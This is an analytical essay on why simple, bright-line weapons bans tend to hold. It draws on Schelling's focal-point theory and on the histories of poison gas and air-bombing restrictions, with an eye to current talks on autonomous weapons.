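# Bright lines and clear definitions in weapons restrictions, from poison gas to autonomous weapons

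## Why a simple line may hold when a complicated one does not

People have tried to ban some weapons for more than two thousand years. The Hindu Laws of Manu forbade barbed, poisoned and burning weapons. In 1139 a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but crossbows were common in European armies by the end of that century. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, trace this history and sort modern limits by the stage at which they apply. Some limits keep a technology from spreading, some forbid states to make or store a weapon, some cap the number a state may own, and some govern only how armies use it in war. Most of these limits are set by treaties, but a few are tacit, meaning that adversaries keep them without having negotiated them.

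Some limits on weapons have survived long and bitter wars, while others have collapsed early in the first war that tested them. One explanation is that the durable limits are bright lines, meaning limits so clear that both sides can tell, with little judgement, whether an act crosses them. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea around 1960 with poison gas and nuclear weapons in mind. It has new importance because governments are now negotiating in Geneva over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is unclear whether anyone can draw a line around these weapons as plain as "no gas", and the answer depends partly on why plain lines work, if they do.

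### Bargaining without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked people in New Haven to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York City, with no agreed place and no way to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central was the right answer only because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that parties converge on, even without an agreement, because it stands out to all of them.

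The same thing happened when interests conflicted. In one puzzle, two commanders each had to order troops to occupy a line on a map. Both wanted as much ground as possible but also wanted to avoid a clash. If their lines overlapped, or left much ground empty between them, they would fight. A river ran across the map. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 drew their line along it, and most of those playing the other commander did too. The 15 players who chose something else drew 14 different lines. A road might have served as well as a river, but the map had several roads and only one river, so a player who settled on a road still had to guess which one the other player would choose.

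In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without conferring. Most players chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, the proportional split no longer stood out, and most players fell back on the simpler equal split.

These were small, informal samples (Schelling called them unscientific), and nobody's life depended on the answer. They support the fairly modest conclusion that people can coordinate without speaking, and that they do it by choosing whatever is conspicuous and unique.

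Schelling then argued that enemies at war are often in the same position. Both want to keep the war from getting worse, but they have few ways to talk, distrust what they hear, and worry that an offer to negotiate will look like weakness. So they bargain through what they do and refrain from doing. He took this further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). A side that bargains through its actions has to put its proposal into a pattern the enemy can recognise, which leaves "little room for fine print".

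Schelling took his main examples from the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan. Both limits followed boundaries that everyone knew. Another example came from the earlier war in Indochina, where the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. Schelling thought that if the United States had wanted to do more, it could have sent aircraft too and had the enemy understand that it meant aircraft only. It could not so easily have sent "some" ground forces and conveyed how many more would follow, because no particular number of soldiers is an obvious place to stop.

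The same argument applies to open negotiation. A party making a concession needs a stopping point that the other side will find credible. In Schelling's example, a negotiator has been demanding 60 per cent. If he comes down to 50 he can hold firm, but if he comes down to 49 the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Fifty has no special claim to fairness, but stopping there gives him an answer to the challenge "If not here, where?" that he would not have at 49.

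Gas was Schelling's clearest case. The main belligerents of the Second World War did not use it on the battlefield, and he asked what other understanding they could have reached. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces, or only after a warning. Some of these limits would have made sense, and some might have been fairer to the losing side. But each raises further questions, such as who counts as the defender in a counterattack or how near civilians may be. Two enemies guessing separately at a compromise would very likely guess differently, and after one failed attempt they might never find a limit. "No gas" raises fewer questions, and each side would expect the other to think of it.

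Schelling acknowledged that the conspicuous limit may suit one side much better than the other. Tacit bargaining leaves the parties with whatever lines the situation happens to offer, so the disadvantaged side has to accept that limit or have none.

### What a small breach destroys

If a limit rests on expectations, the harm from breaking it depends little on the size of the act. A single gas shell might injure a few people, but the enemy would also conclude that the old understanding no longer binds, and both sides would have to look for a new one in the middle of a battle. In Schelling's account, belligerents often respect a limit because they cannot be sure of finding another in time once it is gone. He added that a breach may also weaken limits nobody has broken, since it is evidence that such limits cannot be relied on.

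The first act that openly breaks a limit matters most. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished two reasons an enemy might respond to it. The first is to recover a military advantage the enemy has just lost. The second is to punish the breach itself or force a return to the old rule, which may be reason enough to respond even when the act made no difference on the battlefield.

Schelling himself qualified his theory in two ways. First, he did not think it showed that tacit limits were likely, only where to look for them. He found the facts that the Korean War stayed limited and that gas went unused in the Second World War more persuasive than all his reasoning. Second, he noticed a case that fits the theory less neatly. The conventions on prisoners of war and the marking of hospitals were full of detail, yet belligerents in the Second World War kept to them to a remarkable extent.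 He explained that governments had worked out the text in peacetime, so in war each side could accept or reject it as it stood, much as people do with a standard contract. Complicated limits seem able to hold when they have been written down beforehand and both sides have the same text.

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplistic picture of how the First World War began and of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Gavin is criticizing the theory of nuclear stability, not focal points, but his finding is a reason to check Schelling's cases against the historical record.

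### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical case, two enemies tacitly accept that each may use 3 units of a weapon a month. Each side's count of the other's use is equally likely to be one too low, correct, or one too high.

Suppose a side retaliates whenever its reading is above 3, and that retaliation ends the limit. An enemy who faithfully keeps to 3 units will still produce a reading of 4 in one month out of three. The limit then has a 2/3 chance of surviving any given month, and its chance of lasting ten months is

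(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017, or about 2%.

This calculation counts only one observer's mistakes. If both sides watch each other and their errors are independent, the chance of getting through a month falls to 4/9, and the chance of lasting ten months to about 0.03%, even though neither side has cheated.

Allowing one more unit, and retaliating only at a reading of 5 or above, stops the false alarms, because honest restraint never produces a 5. But an enemy who now uses 4 units will produce readings of 3, 4 or 5 with equal chance, so the excess goes unanswered in two months out of three. Worse, if both sides drift up to 4 units and come to regard that as normal, a reading of 5 turns up every third month on average and the false alarms return. Stopping them again means allowing yet another unit, which is the slide that Schelling's negotiator feared when he gave up 50 for 49.

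Now set the limit at zero, and suppose that nothing except the weapon itself can produce a reading. When neither side uses it there is nothing to miscount, so restraint never sets off an alarm. When one side does use it, the other may be unsure whether it was one unit or two, but it does not need to know. (If a single unit could escape notice altogether, some cheating would get through. There would still be no false alarms.)

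The advantage depends on that assumption about readings, and so on how easily the banned weapon can be told apart from things that resemble it. Gas can be confused with an industrial leak or ordinary smoke. If these produce a false reading in one month out of three, a zero limit backed by instant retaliation has a 2% chance of lasting ten months, the same as the limit of 3. Ignoring weak readings lets small uses through, as before. If false readings come in only one month out of a hundred, the chance rises to about 90%.

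Real governments are more patient than these. They can ask questions, send inspectors or average their readings, and an average over ten months would quite reliably expose a steady excess of one unit. It is easier for governments to be this patient in peacetime than during a war.

### Four properties that come apart

"No gas" has several virtues at once. It is useful to separate them, since many other limits have some and lack the rest.

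- *Simplicity*: the limit fits in a few words and needs no list of conditions, so that two parties who have never spoken would word it in much the same way.
- *Visibility*: the other side can see whether someone has crossed the line.
- *All-or-nothing scope*: the limit forbids every use of a category, as opposed to some amounts, purposes or targets.
- *A natural stopping place*: the line falls at a gap, such as a river or the difference between none and some, so that a point slightly further on is not an equally good candidate.

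A limit of ten shells a day is simple, but any reason to stop at ten applies equally to eleven. The Yalu was a visible and natural stopping place, yet it restricted only where the armies fought, and within that area they fought without much restraint. A ban on some type of targeting software could be all-or-nothing, but an enemy who sees only the outside of the missile could not tell whether the ban was being obeyed. The rule "gas only for the defender" is short, though armies would disagree constantly about what it meant.

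Lawyers draw a related distinction between a rule, whose content is set in advance by something like a number or a named object, and a standard, which uses a word like "appropriate" or "meaningful" and leaves its content to be judged case by case. Bright lines are rules, but some rules, such as the limit of three units a month, are not bright lines.

### The record of past bans

Scharre and Lamberth turned Schelling's point into a criterion for arms control in general. They argue that whether a limit succeeds depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States decide whether they want a limit by weighing the weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they find it. Feasibility depends on how many countries have to agree, whether armed forces can comply, whether others can check, and whether everyone understands what restraint the limit requires. Scharre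 and Lamberth call this last element, clarity, essential.

Their evidence is a comparison of historical cases. In their judgement, total bans on chemical and biological weapons, exploding bullets, blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions have largely succeeded because states defined the weapon clearly and prohibited it outright. The early twentieth-century rules for submarines and aerial bombing, which allowed the weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others, failed in wartime as belligerents extended their attacks to the forbidden targets.

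Scharre and Lamberth admit two groups of exceptions. The first is the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which have a simple headline but complicated definitions that contain the compromises. They take this as a sign that the drafters understood how much stigma a total prohibition carries. The second is the treaties between Washington and Moscow on missiles and missile defences, which worked for years despite their intricate rules. Only two parties had to agree on those rules, which covered what each side built or deployed in peacetime, when states are less tempted to break them. That fits fairly well with Schelling's remark about the prisoner-of-war conventions. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the study, Lamberth and Scharre say outright that simplicity is a major advantage but not always a requirement. They add that limits which forces can break by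 accident are harder to keep, which is another form of the false-alarm problem.

The comparison is suggestive but weaker than it may look. It covers only a dozen or so cases, and the same two people judged both how clear each limit was and how well it worked, knowing the outcome. It is also a little generous to count the bans on mines and cluster munitions as simple. If a treaty with pages of definitions counts as simple because its first article is short, it is hard to think of a successful ban that would count against the criterion. The two columns also differ in more than clarity, since aircraft and submarines, unlike exploding bullets, were among the most valuable weapons of the century.

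Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and because the term covers so much. They say a pledge to keep AI out of war would be like nineteenth-century states pledging not to use industry in war. Those states did manage to restrict particular products of industry, though, and Scharre and Lamberth think narrower limits on particular military uses of AI may also be possible.

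Two legal scholars had earlier drawn up their own lists. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight factors in a successful ban, including "clear and narrowly tailored prohibitions," whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether armies have another way of doing the same job, and which states sign. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, lists six: a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military medicine can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the existing order, and its notoriety. All six describe the weapon or its reputation rather than the wording of the limit.

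Crootof, writing on Lawfare, found that autonomous weapons share few traits with weapons that states have successfully banned. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, concluded that states were unlikely to accept a specific and widely ratified ban soon, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

### Useless weapons and the fear of reprisal

Crootof and Watts agree that a weapon's effectiveness matters most. This is a problem for Schelling's argument, because states may keep the clear bans only because they never much wanted the weapons. The protocol against fragments that X-rays cannot detect is as clear as a ban can be, and it had 115 parties when Watts wrote. But Watts points out that no army is known to have used such weapons widely and that they offer no special advantage. The decree against crossbows was also fairly clear, but it failed because crossbows won battles.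 Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of no great value. They say the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons illustrates this best, since nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet the states that have them will not give them up.

A stronger form of the objection is that a weapon's low value may also make its ban simple. Governments need exceptions for a useful weapon, and these fill the text with conditions, but they can forbid a weapon of little use in one sentence. Simplicity and survival would then go together because both result from low value, without either causing the other.

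Gas did have some military value. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of it forces troops to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot, and that far more states would have used gas if military value decided everything. They attribute the restraint partly to the suffering gas causes and partly to fear that the enemy would respond in kind.

Fear of reprisal is the other half of the objection, and it has better statistical support. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was key to compliance, and that violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other. This is consistent with Schelling's view in *Arms and Influence* that only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce the understanding about gas. Reprisal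 gives each side a reason to keep some limit, and the focal point determines which one. In the numerical illustration, a threat to retaliate protects a limit of zero rather well but the limit of 3 units very poorly. A sceptic who thinks that fear explains everything still has to explain why it did not lead the belligerents to use gas sparingly. The best reply is that small amounts of gas were worth too little to make sparing use appealing, but that reply depends on military value as well as fear.

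The main alternative to Schelling's account is that limits hold when the weapon has little military value. Fear of reprisal is more of a complement to his account. The most direct way to test the two explanations would be to compare clear and vague limits on weapons of similar value, or on the same weapon at different times. If clear limits on useful weapons last no longer than vague ones, clarity matters little. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft or submarines might have succeeded where rules about their use failed, but this is a guess, and not an especially likely one given how useful both turned out to be. The long non-use of nuclear weapons is the strongest candidate for a clear limit that has held on a useful weapon, though fear of reprisal is also greatest there.

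Cases in which one side cannot strike back in kind would help to isolate the effect of fear of reprisal. If restraint regularly fails against weak opponents and holds against strong ones, that fear is sustaining the limit, however the limit is worded. Records of private discussions could also show whether officials rejected a small use because the weapon was ineffective, as the sceptic would expect, or because nobody could say where its use would stop, as Schelling predicted.

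The explanations also differ about what happens after the line is first crossed. If armies decide by usefulness, they should use the weapon wherever it helps them and ignore it elsewhere, whether or not the other side has already used it. If the threat of reprisal alone restrains them, the victim should retaliate roughly in proportion, and restraint may then return. Schelling's account makes the riskier prediction that even one small, open breach will be hard to contain, because neither side can find the next place to stop.

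## Poison gas: a ban evaded in 1915 and a limit kept in 1939–45

The history of poison gas offers a test of that prediction. States broke one ban on gas in the First World War and mostly kept another in the Second. The later ban had simpler wording, but by then armies also knew much more about what gas could and could not do, so the wording alone may not explain the difference.

### The sentence of 1899

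A peace conference at The Hague adopted the first ban in 1899, before gas was an important weapon. In the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agree not to use projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

The wording narrows that promise. "Projectiles" covers shells and grenades but not gas released from an open valve. "Sole object" makes this a design-based definition, which depends on what a weapon's makers meant it to do, and a shell that scatters metal as well as gas has two objects. "Deleterious" is vague, and lawyers later disagreed about whether it included gases that irritate without killing. The declaration also applied only between its parties, and it lapsed once a state outside it joined the war. The United States never signed, so the declaration had arguably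 lapsed by its own terms when the country entered the war in April 1917, regardless of what anyone had done before.

The notice of accession that Britain sent in August 1907, now in the treaty archive of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), omits the word "sole" from the promise. The word may not have seemed important at the time.

### From sneezing powder to chlorine

Both sides began with irritants. In August 1914 French troops tried tear gas grenades, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October German guns fired 3,000 shells containing shrapnel and an irritant powder at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, but the powder had no effect. On 31 January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions near Bolimów, in Poland, where the cold kept the liquid from evaporating. A lawyer could argue that spreading gas was not the sole object of shells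 that also carried shrapnel or explosive.

The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. Haber preferred to deliver it by artillery, but the army was short of shells, so his teams dug cylinders into the front line near Ypres, in Belgium, and waited for a favourable wind. They called off seven attempts. On 22 April 1915 they opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front and released about 150 tons of gas. The French troops in its path fled. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns, but they had brought up no reserves to exploit the gap.

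Nobody knows how many people the cloud killed. A common figure is 1,000 dead and 4,000 or 5,000 injured, though some accounts give 5,000 dead. *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare* argues that the deaths were more probably in the hundreds and that propaganda obscured the truth.

Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth observe that this was technically correct about Ypres but awkward because Germany had already fired gas shells twice. In *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (edited by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), the legal historian Miloš Vec collects the other arguments that German officials and lawyers made, mostly after the war. They said that gas was not "poison", that it caused no unnecessary suffering, and that Germany was merely retaliating because France had used it first. Another argument was that spreading gas was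 not the sole object of the later gas shells, because their main purpose was to render the enemy harmless. On that reading, the declaration would have forbidden nothing. The claim of reprisal is also hard to reconcile with the other arguments, because a reprisal responds to a breach and so presupposes that the rule was in force.

The loophole probably did not cause the attack. The army chose cylinders to save ammunition. Haber later said that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had personally checked the law, but Vec reports that the historian Isabel Hull could find no document explaining the decision. The wording did give Germany an argument to use afterwards. A tighter text would have removed that argument, which was about projectiles, but Germany could still have argued reprisal and military necessity.

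### Was gas already poison?

Article 23(a) of the Hague regulations on land war also forbade armies to use poison or poisoned weapons. It applied whether or not the poison came from a shell, and whether or not spreading it was the weapon's sole object. Chlorine is a poison, so on a plain reading the article covered the cylinders, and it may have covered the irritant shells as well. A note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, supports this view by treating the gas declaration as one expression of an older customary ban on poison.

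But hardly anyone had read the rule that way before the war. Vec finds that commentators illustrated it with contaminated wells, food and weapons, and that very few considered gas. The French lawyer Frantz Despagnet did, comparing the poisoning of air with the poisoning of water in 1905. Even in 1918, the French professor Antoine Pillet held that Article 23(a) covered only solid and liquid poisons, because states had dealt with gas separately. The specific declaration on gas may thus have weakened the general rule by suggesting that it did not cover gas.

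The case that Article 23(a) already forbade the chlorine attack seems to me stronger than the case against, and weaker for irritants.

Either way, reaching that conclusion required a legal argument, and opposing soldiers could not have counted on each other to make the same one.

### Escalation to 1918

Schelling's account fits what happened next fairly well. The British replied with chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, where their own gas injured more than 2,600 of their men in three days. In early 1916 the French filled artillery shells with phosgene, which is more toxic than chlorine, and the Germans answered with a similar shell. By then neither side pretended to respect the declaration. In 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lingers on the ground. Haber had advised against using it unless Germany could win within a year, because the enemy would copy it.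 The French had done so by the summer of 1918. At the armistice, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition that the Germans were firing, 35 per cent of what the French were firing and 25 per cent of what the British were firing.

The usual estimate is that gas killed 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million in total, although Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, gives a lower figure of about half a million victims in all. In February 1918 the Red Cross appealed to the belligerents to stop using gas. The Allies replied that they were using it in reprisal, and the gas shelling continued.

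So once a large and open breach had occurred, nobody found a weaker limit to observe. However, the earlier French grenades and German irritant shells had also crossed the line, at least in spirit, and they set off no comparable race because they were feeble enough to ignore. Generals desperate to break the deadlock in the trenches might also have adopted any weapon that looked promising, whether or not the understanding against gas had collapsed.

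### How the ban lost its loopholes

After the war, the experts favoured a partial ban on gas. In 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers said gas was cruel, but no more so than some other methods if armies used it only against combatants. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee saw no way to limit the use of gas against enemy forces and concluded that the only practicable ban was on gassing cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation rejected this advice and proposed abolishing chemical warfare. The other delegations agreed, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines.

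*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the ban was revived at a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed to forbid exports of gas for war. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against countries that had one. War gases were also hard to distinguish from industrial chemicals, since many substances were both. A customs officer could not tell from a tank of chlorine what its owner intended. A ban on use avoided much of this trouble, because an army that releases chlorine over a trench is clearly using it as a weapon.

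The conference's legal committee could not agree that international law already prohibited gas, which is awkward for anyone who thinks Article 23(a) had settled the matter. The delegates therefore wrote a separate protocol, barely a page long, and signed it on 17 June 1925. It condemns the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of any similar liquid, material or device. Projectiles and sole objects have gone, so neither shrapnel nor a cylinder offers a way out. At Poland's insistence the delegates added bacteriological weapons. (The words "other gases" later produced a long dispute over tear gas.)

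The Protocol's text was simple, but its obligations were complicated. Zanders explains that it is a contract that binds the parties only towards one another and does not forbid them to make or store gas. When they joined, many governments added reservations saying that they would owe nothing to states outside the Protocol and would be free to use gas against any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, used it first. In practice the ban became a promise not to use gas first, and it did not protect colonies or insurgents. The United States and Japan did not ratify the Protocol before the Second World War.

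### Why the gas stayed in storage

By the Second World War the British, Americans, Germans and Soviets each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and German chemists had developed nerve agents. Yet apart from a few incidents in Poland, which may have been accidents or unauthorised, the European belligerents did not use gas against one another on the battlefield. Germany did use gas in the Holocaust, in gas chambers, to murder people who could not retaliate.

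Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation, and the records support it well. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would be worthwhile. They advised that it would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth think this combination of low military value and fear of retaliation was what mattered. Gas had been an unknown that might win the war in 1915, but by 1939 commanders expected it to make the fighting more horrible without changing the result. Scharre and Lamberth call the Protocol a helpful focal point but not the decisive factor.

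The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), puts more weight on organisational culture, a military service's beliefs about how to fight. The German army had built its doctrine around rapid movement, and the British air force around bombing with explosives. Gas suited neither, so the services prepared for it half-heartedly, then advised against using it partly because they were unready. Legro also points out that the interwar rules on submarines were at least as firmly established as the ban on gas, yet collapsed early in the war. If he is right, clear and well-supported wording is not enough to make a restriction hold.

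Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) starts from the stigma against gas. Price argues that governments singled gas out as illegitimate in 1899, before it had a record of use in war, and that later treaties, wartime experience and fears for cities built on that judgement. Officials who absorbed it came to see gas as something a civilised state did not use. Schelling's "no gas" does not depend on that belief, since two governments with no moral objection to gas could still both keep to the limit as a focal point.

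American decisions in the Pacific help distinguish between these accounts. The historian Walter Grunden, in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, writes that William Porter, head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, pressed to use gas against dug-in Japanese troops after the costly landing at Tarawa in November 1943. Roosevelt and his chiefs refused because they feared it would give Hitler a justification for using gas against the coming invasion of France. This is close to the reasoning Schelling describes, since they did not trust a limit that allowed gas in the Pacific but not in Europe to hold.

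Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that danger. George Marshall, the US army chief of staff, then proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan and was again refused, on moral and policy grounds. Japan had by then stopped making gas on a large scale, so stigma explains this refusal better than fear of reprisal does. The refusal may also be partly explained by American preparations, which lagged throughout the war. The case is an incomplete test, because the United States was still stockpiling gas for the invasion when the atomic bombs ended the war.

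### Ethiopia, China and Bari

Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol when Italian aircraft began to drop mustard gas on Ethiopian forces in December 1935. The text was as clear as it would be in 1939, but Italy violated it anyway, against an opponent with no gas and little protection. The fear-of-retaliation explanation predicts this very well. Legro's theory can accommodate it if Italian commanders were readier than others to use gas, but that needs separate evidence. Price can answer that the stigma protected mainly those whom Europeans counted as civilised. But in colonial wars, the people Europeans did not count as civilised were usually also unable to retaliate, so Ethiopia does little to distinguish his account from deterrence. In Schelling's terms, the case illustrates that a focal point gives the stronger side no reason to stop if the weaker side has nothing to offer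 in return.

Japan's war in China is more informative, because the same army used gas on one enemy and held it back from another. China complained to the League in 1937 that Japanese forces were using mustard gas, phosgene and tear gases against its troops and civilians. Against American forces Japan used almost none. A belief in the Japanese army that gas was useful, or a lack of stigma about it, cannot explain that difference, since both were the same on either front. The ability to retaliate can. Roosevelt had publicly threatened to answer Japanese gas in kind, and the general who had run the army's gas school, Akiyama Kinsei, told interrogators after the war that the threat had probably kept gas attacks from spreading across the Pacific. (Prisoners may tell their captors what they want to hear, but Japanese conduct fits the story.)

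In the summer of 1944 the Japanese army went further and recalled its gas munitions from the field to rear depots, because it worried that a desperate, isolated unit might use them and bring on full-scale retaliation. This is good evidence for Schelling's claim that leaders fear a small breach out of proportion to its size. But an American intelligence report that Grunden cites found that Japan was prepared to overlook small local uses by the Allies to avoid general gas warfare. If the Allies had used gas in this way, the limit might have survived because both sides preferred to ignore the breach.

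The Allies behaved similarly over China. Their stated policy was to treat a gas attack on any ally as an attack on themselves, so Japan's use of gas there had already given them grounds to retaliate, but they did not. The limit that survived this breach was closer to "no gas between powers that can both use it" than to "no gas".

An accidental release of gas at Bari, a port in southern Italy, tested the limit. On 2 December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship, the *John Harvey*, that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs for use in retaliation. The gas spread through the oily water and the smoke, injuring more than 600 servicemen and sailors and killing more than 80 of them, along with an unknown number of townspeople. Doctors did not know at first what they were treating, and it was possible that the Germans had dropped the gas. An army doctor, Stewart Alexander, traced it to an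 American bomb casing from the harbour. If the Allies had retaliated as soon as gas was detected, they would have started a gas war that night. They investigated instead, and for a time kept the matter secret. Neither side treated the disaster as a first use of gas. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid gas, which made them patient with ambiguous evidence, but a deliberate attack would have been much harder to explain away.

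Together, these cases suggest that the threat of retaliation explains who was spared better than the clarity of the rule does. Clarity mainly affected the form that restraint took. Leaders who feared a gas war used no gas at all and did not try to agree on a tolerable amount.

### Breaches since 1945

The Allies did little to punish the gas attacks in China. Jeanne Guillemin, also writing in Friedrich and colleagues, shows that prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial dropped China's charges under the influence of American military intelligence. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq used it extensively against Iran in the war of 1980–88, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it at Halabja in 1988. Scharre and Lamberth attribute extensive use to both Iran and Iraq, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. The Syrian government killed civilians with nerve gas in 2013 and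 2017. Most of the victims in these wars had no gas to retaliate with, and many had no masks.

The limit has survived open breaches, and governments responded to several of these attacks by strengthening the law. The Protocol gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating the attacks in the Iran–Iraq war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned possession as well as use. Its parties promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which removes the old right to reply in kind. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stocks. A written rule gives states an agreed text to reaffirm after a breach, which two armies relying on a tacit limit do not have.

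The limit has been much less reliable for people facing a government that does not fear retaliation. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons, including chlorine, which it could keep because industry and waterworks need it. Under what Zanders calls the General Purpose Criterion, the Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. This definition covers chlorine whether it is released from a cylinder, a barrel or a shell, but inspectors who find a tank of it in peacetime still have to judge what it is for.

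## Air bombardment and submarines: limits that depended on the target

The governments that left gas in storage during the Second World War had also promised not to bomb civilians. They broke that promise, and by 1945 air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of people in German and Japanese cities. Unlike the rule against gas, the rules on bombing let aircraft attack some targets and not others. Whether a raid was lawful depended largely on what the crew was aiming at, which people on the ground could not see. The rules on submarines also depended on the target. Governments had tried a complete ban on bombing from the air before settling for limits of this kind.

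### A complete ban that expired

At the Hague conference of 1899, which also adopted the declaration on gas, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The delegates agreed to five years. *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899) prohibited this form of attack and "other new methods of a similar nature". Like the gas declaration, it applied only in wars between its parties and ceased to apply once a non-party joined. But it had no equivalent of the "sole object" loophole, since dropping any bomb from the air would have broken it.

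States accepted the ban easily because balloons made poor bombers. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, recounts that when Austria sent balloons carrying explosives against Venice in 1849, the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, argued that such an inaccurate weapon would injure bystanders without helping its user, but that a steerable aircraft might one day hit important points and even decide a battle. He persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years. By then, the US government was paying for Samuel Langley's experiments with a flying machine.

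Royse's conclusion that the delegates gave up only what they could not use is a little too simple, because a sub-commission had first voted for a permanent ban, and a Dutch general had objected on principle to "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky". But the later history supports it. The ban expired in September 1905. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could be steered and aeroplanes could fly, and only 27 of the 44 states present signed a renewal, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign.

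The renewed ban was to last until the end of a third conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* lists Ethiopia as joining in August 1935. Two months later Italy invaded Ethiopia with an air force that the declaration did not bind. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

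### Why the tests were hard to apply in flight

The 1907 conference also amended Article 25 of the Hague regulations on land war. The article already forbade attacks on undefended towns, and the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air. The rule made sense for armies because, as Royse explains, soldiers could walk into an undefended town, so shelling it first would waste ammunition. An aircraft cannot occupy a town, so if its crew finds an arms factory in an undefended one, they can only bomb the factory or leave it working. The conference recognised this problem for warships and let them shell military stores and workshops in undefended ports, but it made no similar provision for aircraft.

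No one settled what "defended" meant, either. A town with a garrison or a ring of forts clearly counted as defended. The US Army's manual of 1914 also counted a town that troops were merely passing through, and lawyers disagreed about a town that contained only barracks or an arms depot. Aircrews could rarely tell these towns apart from above. A city that installed anti-aircraft guns to protect its people might lose its legal protection as a result. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city had defences and so was a lawful target.

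The First World War had already exposed the weakness of these rules. In August 1914, a German airship bombed Liège, Belgium, and killed nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth treat this as a breach of the Hague prohibitions, but Germany had not joined the balloon declaration and Liège was a fortress. German air raids on Britain later killed about 1,400 people.

In the winter of 1922–23, a Commission of Jurists from six countries tried again to limit bombing. Its *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War and Air Warfare* (1923) forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. The test was no longer whether a place was defended but whether the target was a "military objective", something whose destruction would give the attacker an obvious military advantage. No government ratified the rules.

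A commander who wanted to follow the rules while sending a crew to bomb a factory in a distant city at night would first have had to decide whether the factory was a permitted target. Factories qualified only if they were "important and well-known centres" of arms production. The commander would then have had to consider the factory's location. In the "immediate vicinity" of land fighting, aircraft could bomb a town if enough troops had probably gathered there to justify the danger to civilians. Elsewhere, they could attack only the objective itself, and could not attack it if doing so meant bombing the population indiscriminately.

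The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) criticizes the lack of a definition for "immediate vicinity" and "indiscriminate." A battleship could lawfully scatter shells around a harbour, while its own seaplane might break the law by attacking the same harbour. The article proposes that in crowded cities away from the fighting, attackers could use only methods that kept the destruction within a fixed distance of the target. It leaves the distance blank for experts to fill in. A footnote adds that the distance must allow for the least accurate bomber likely to be used, so the limit would have permitted whatever accuracy bombers already had.

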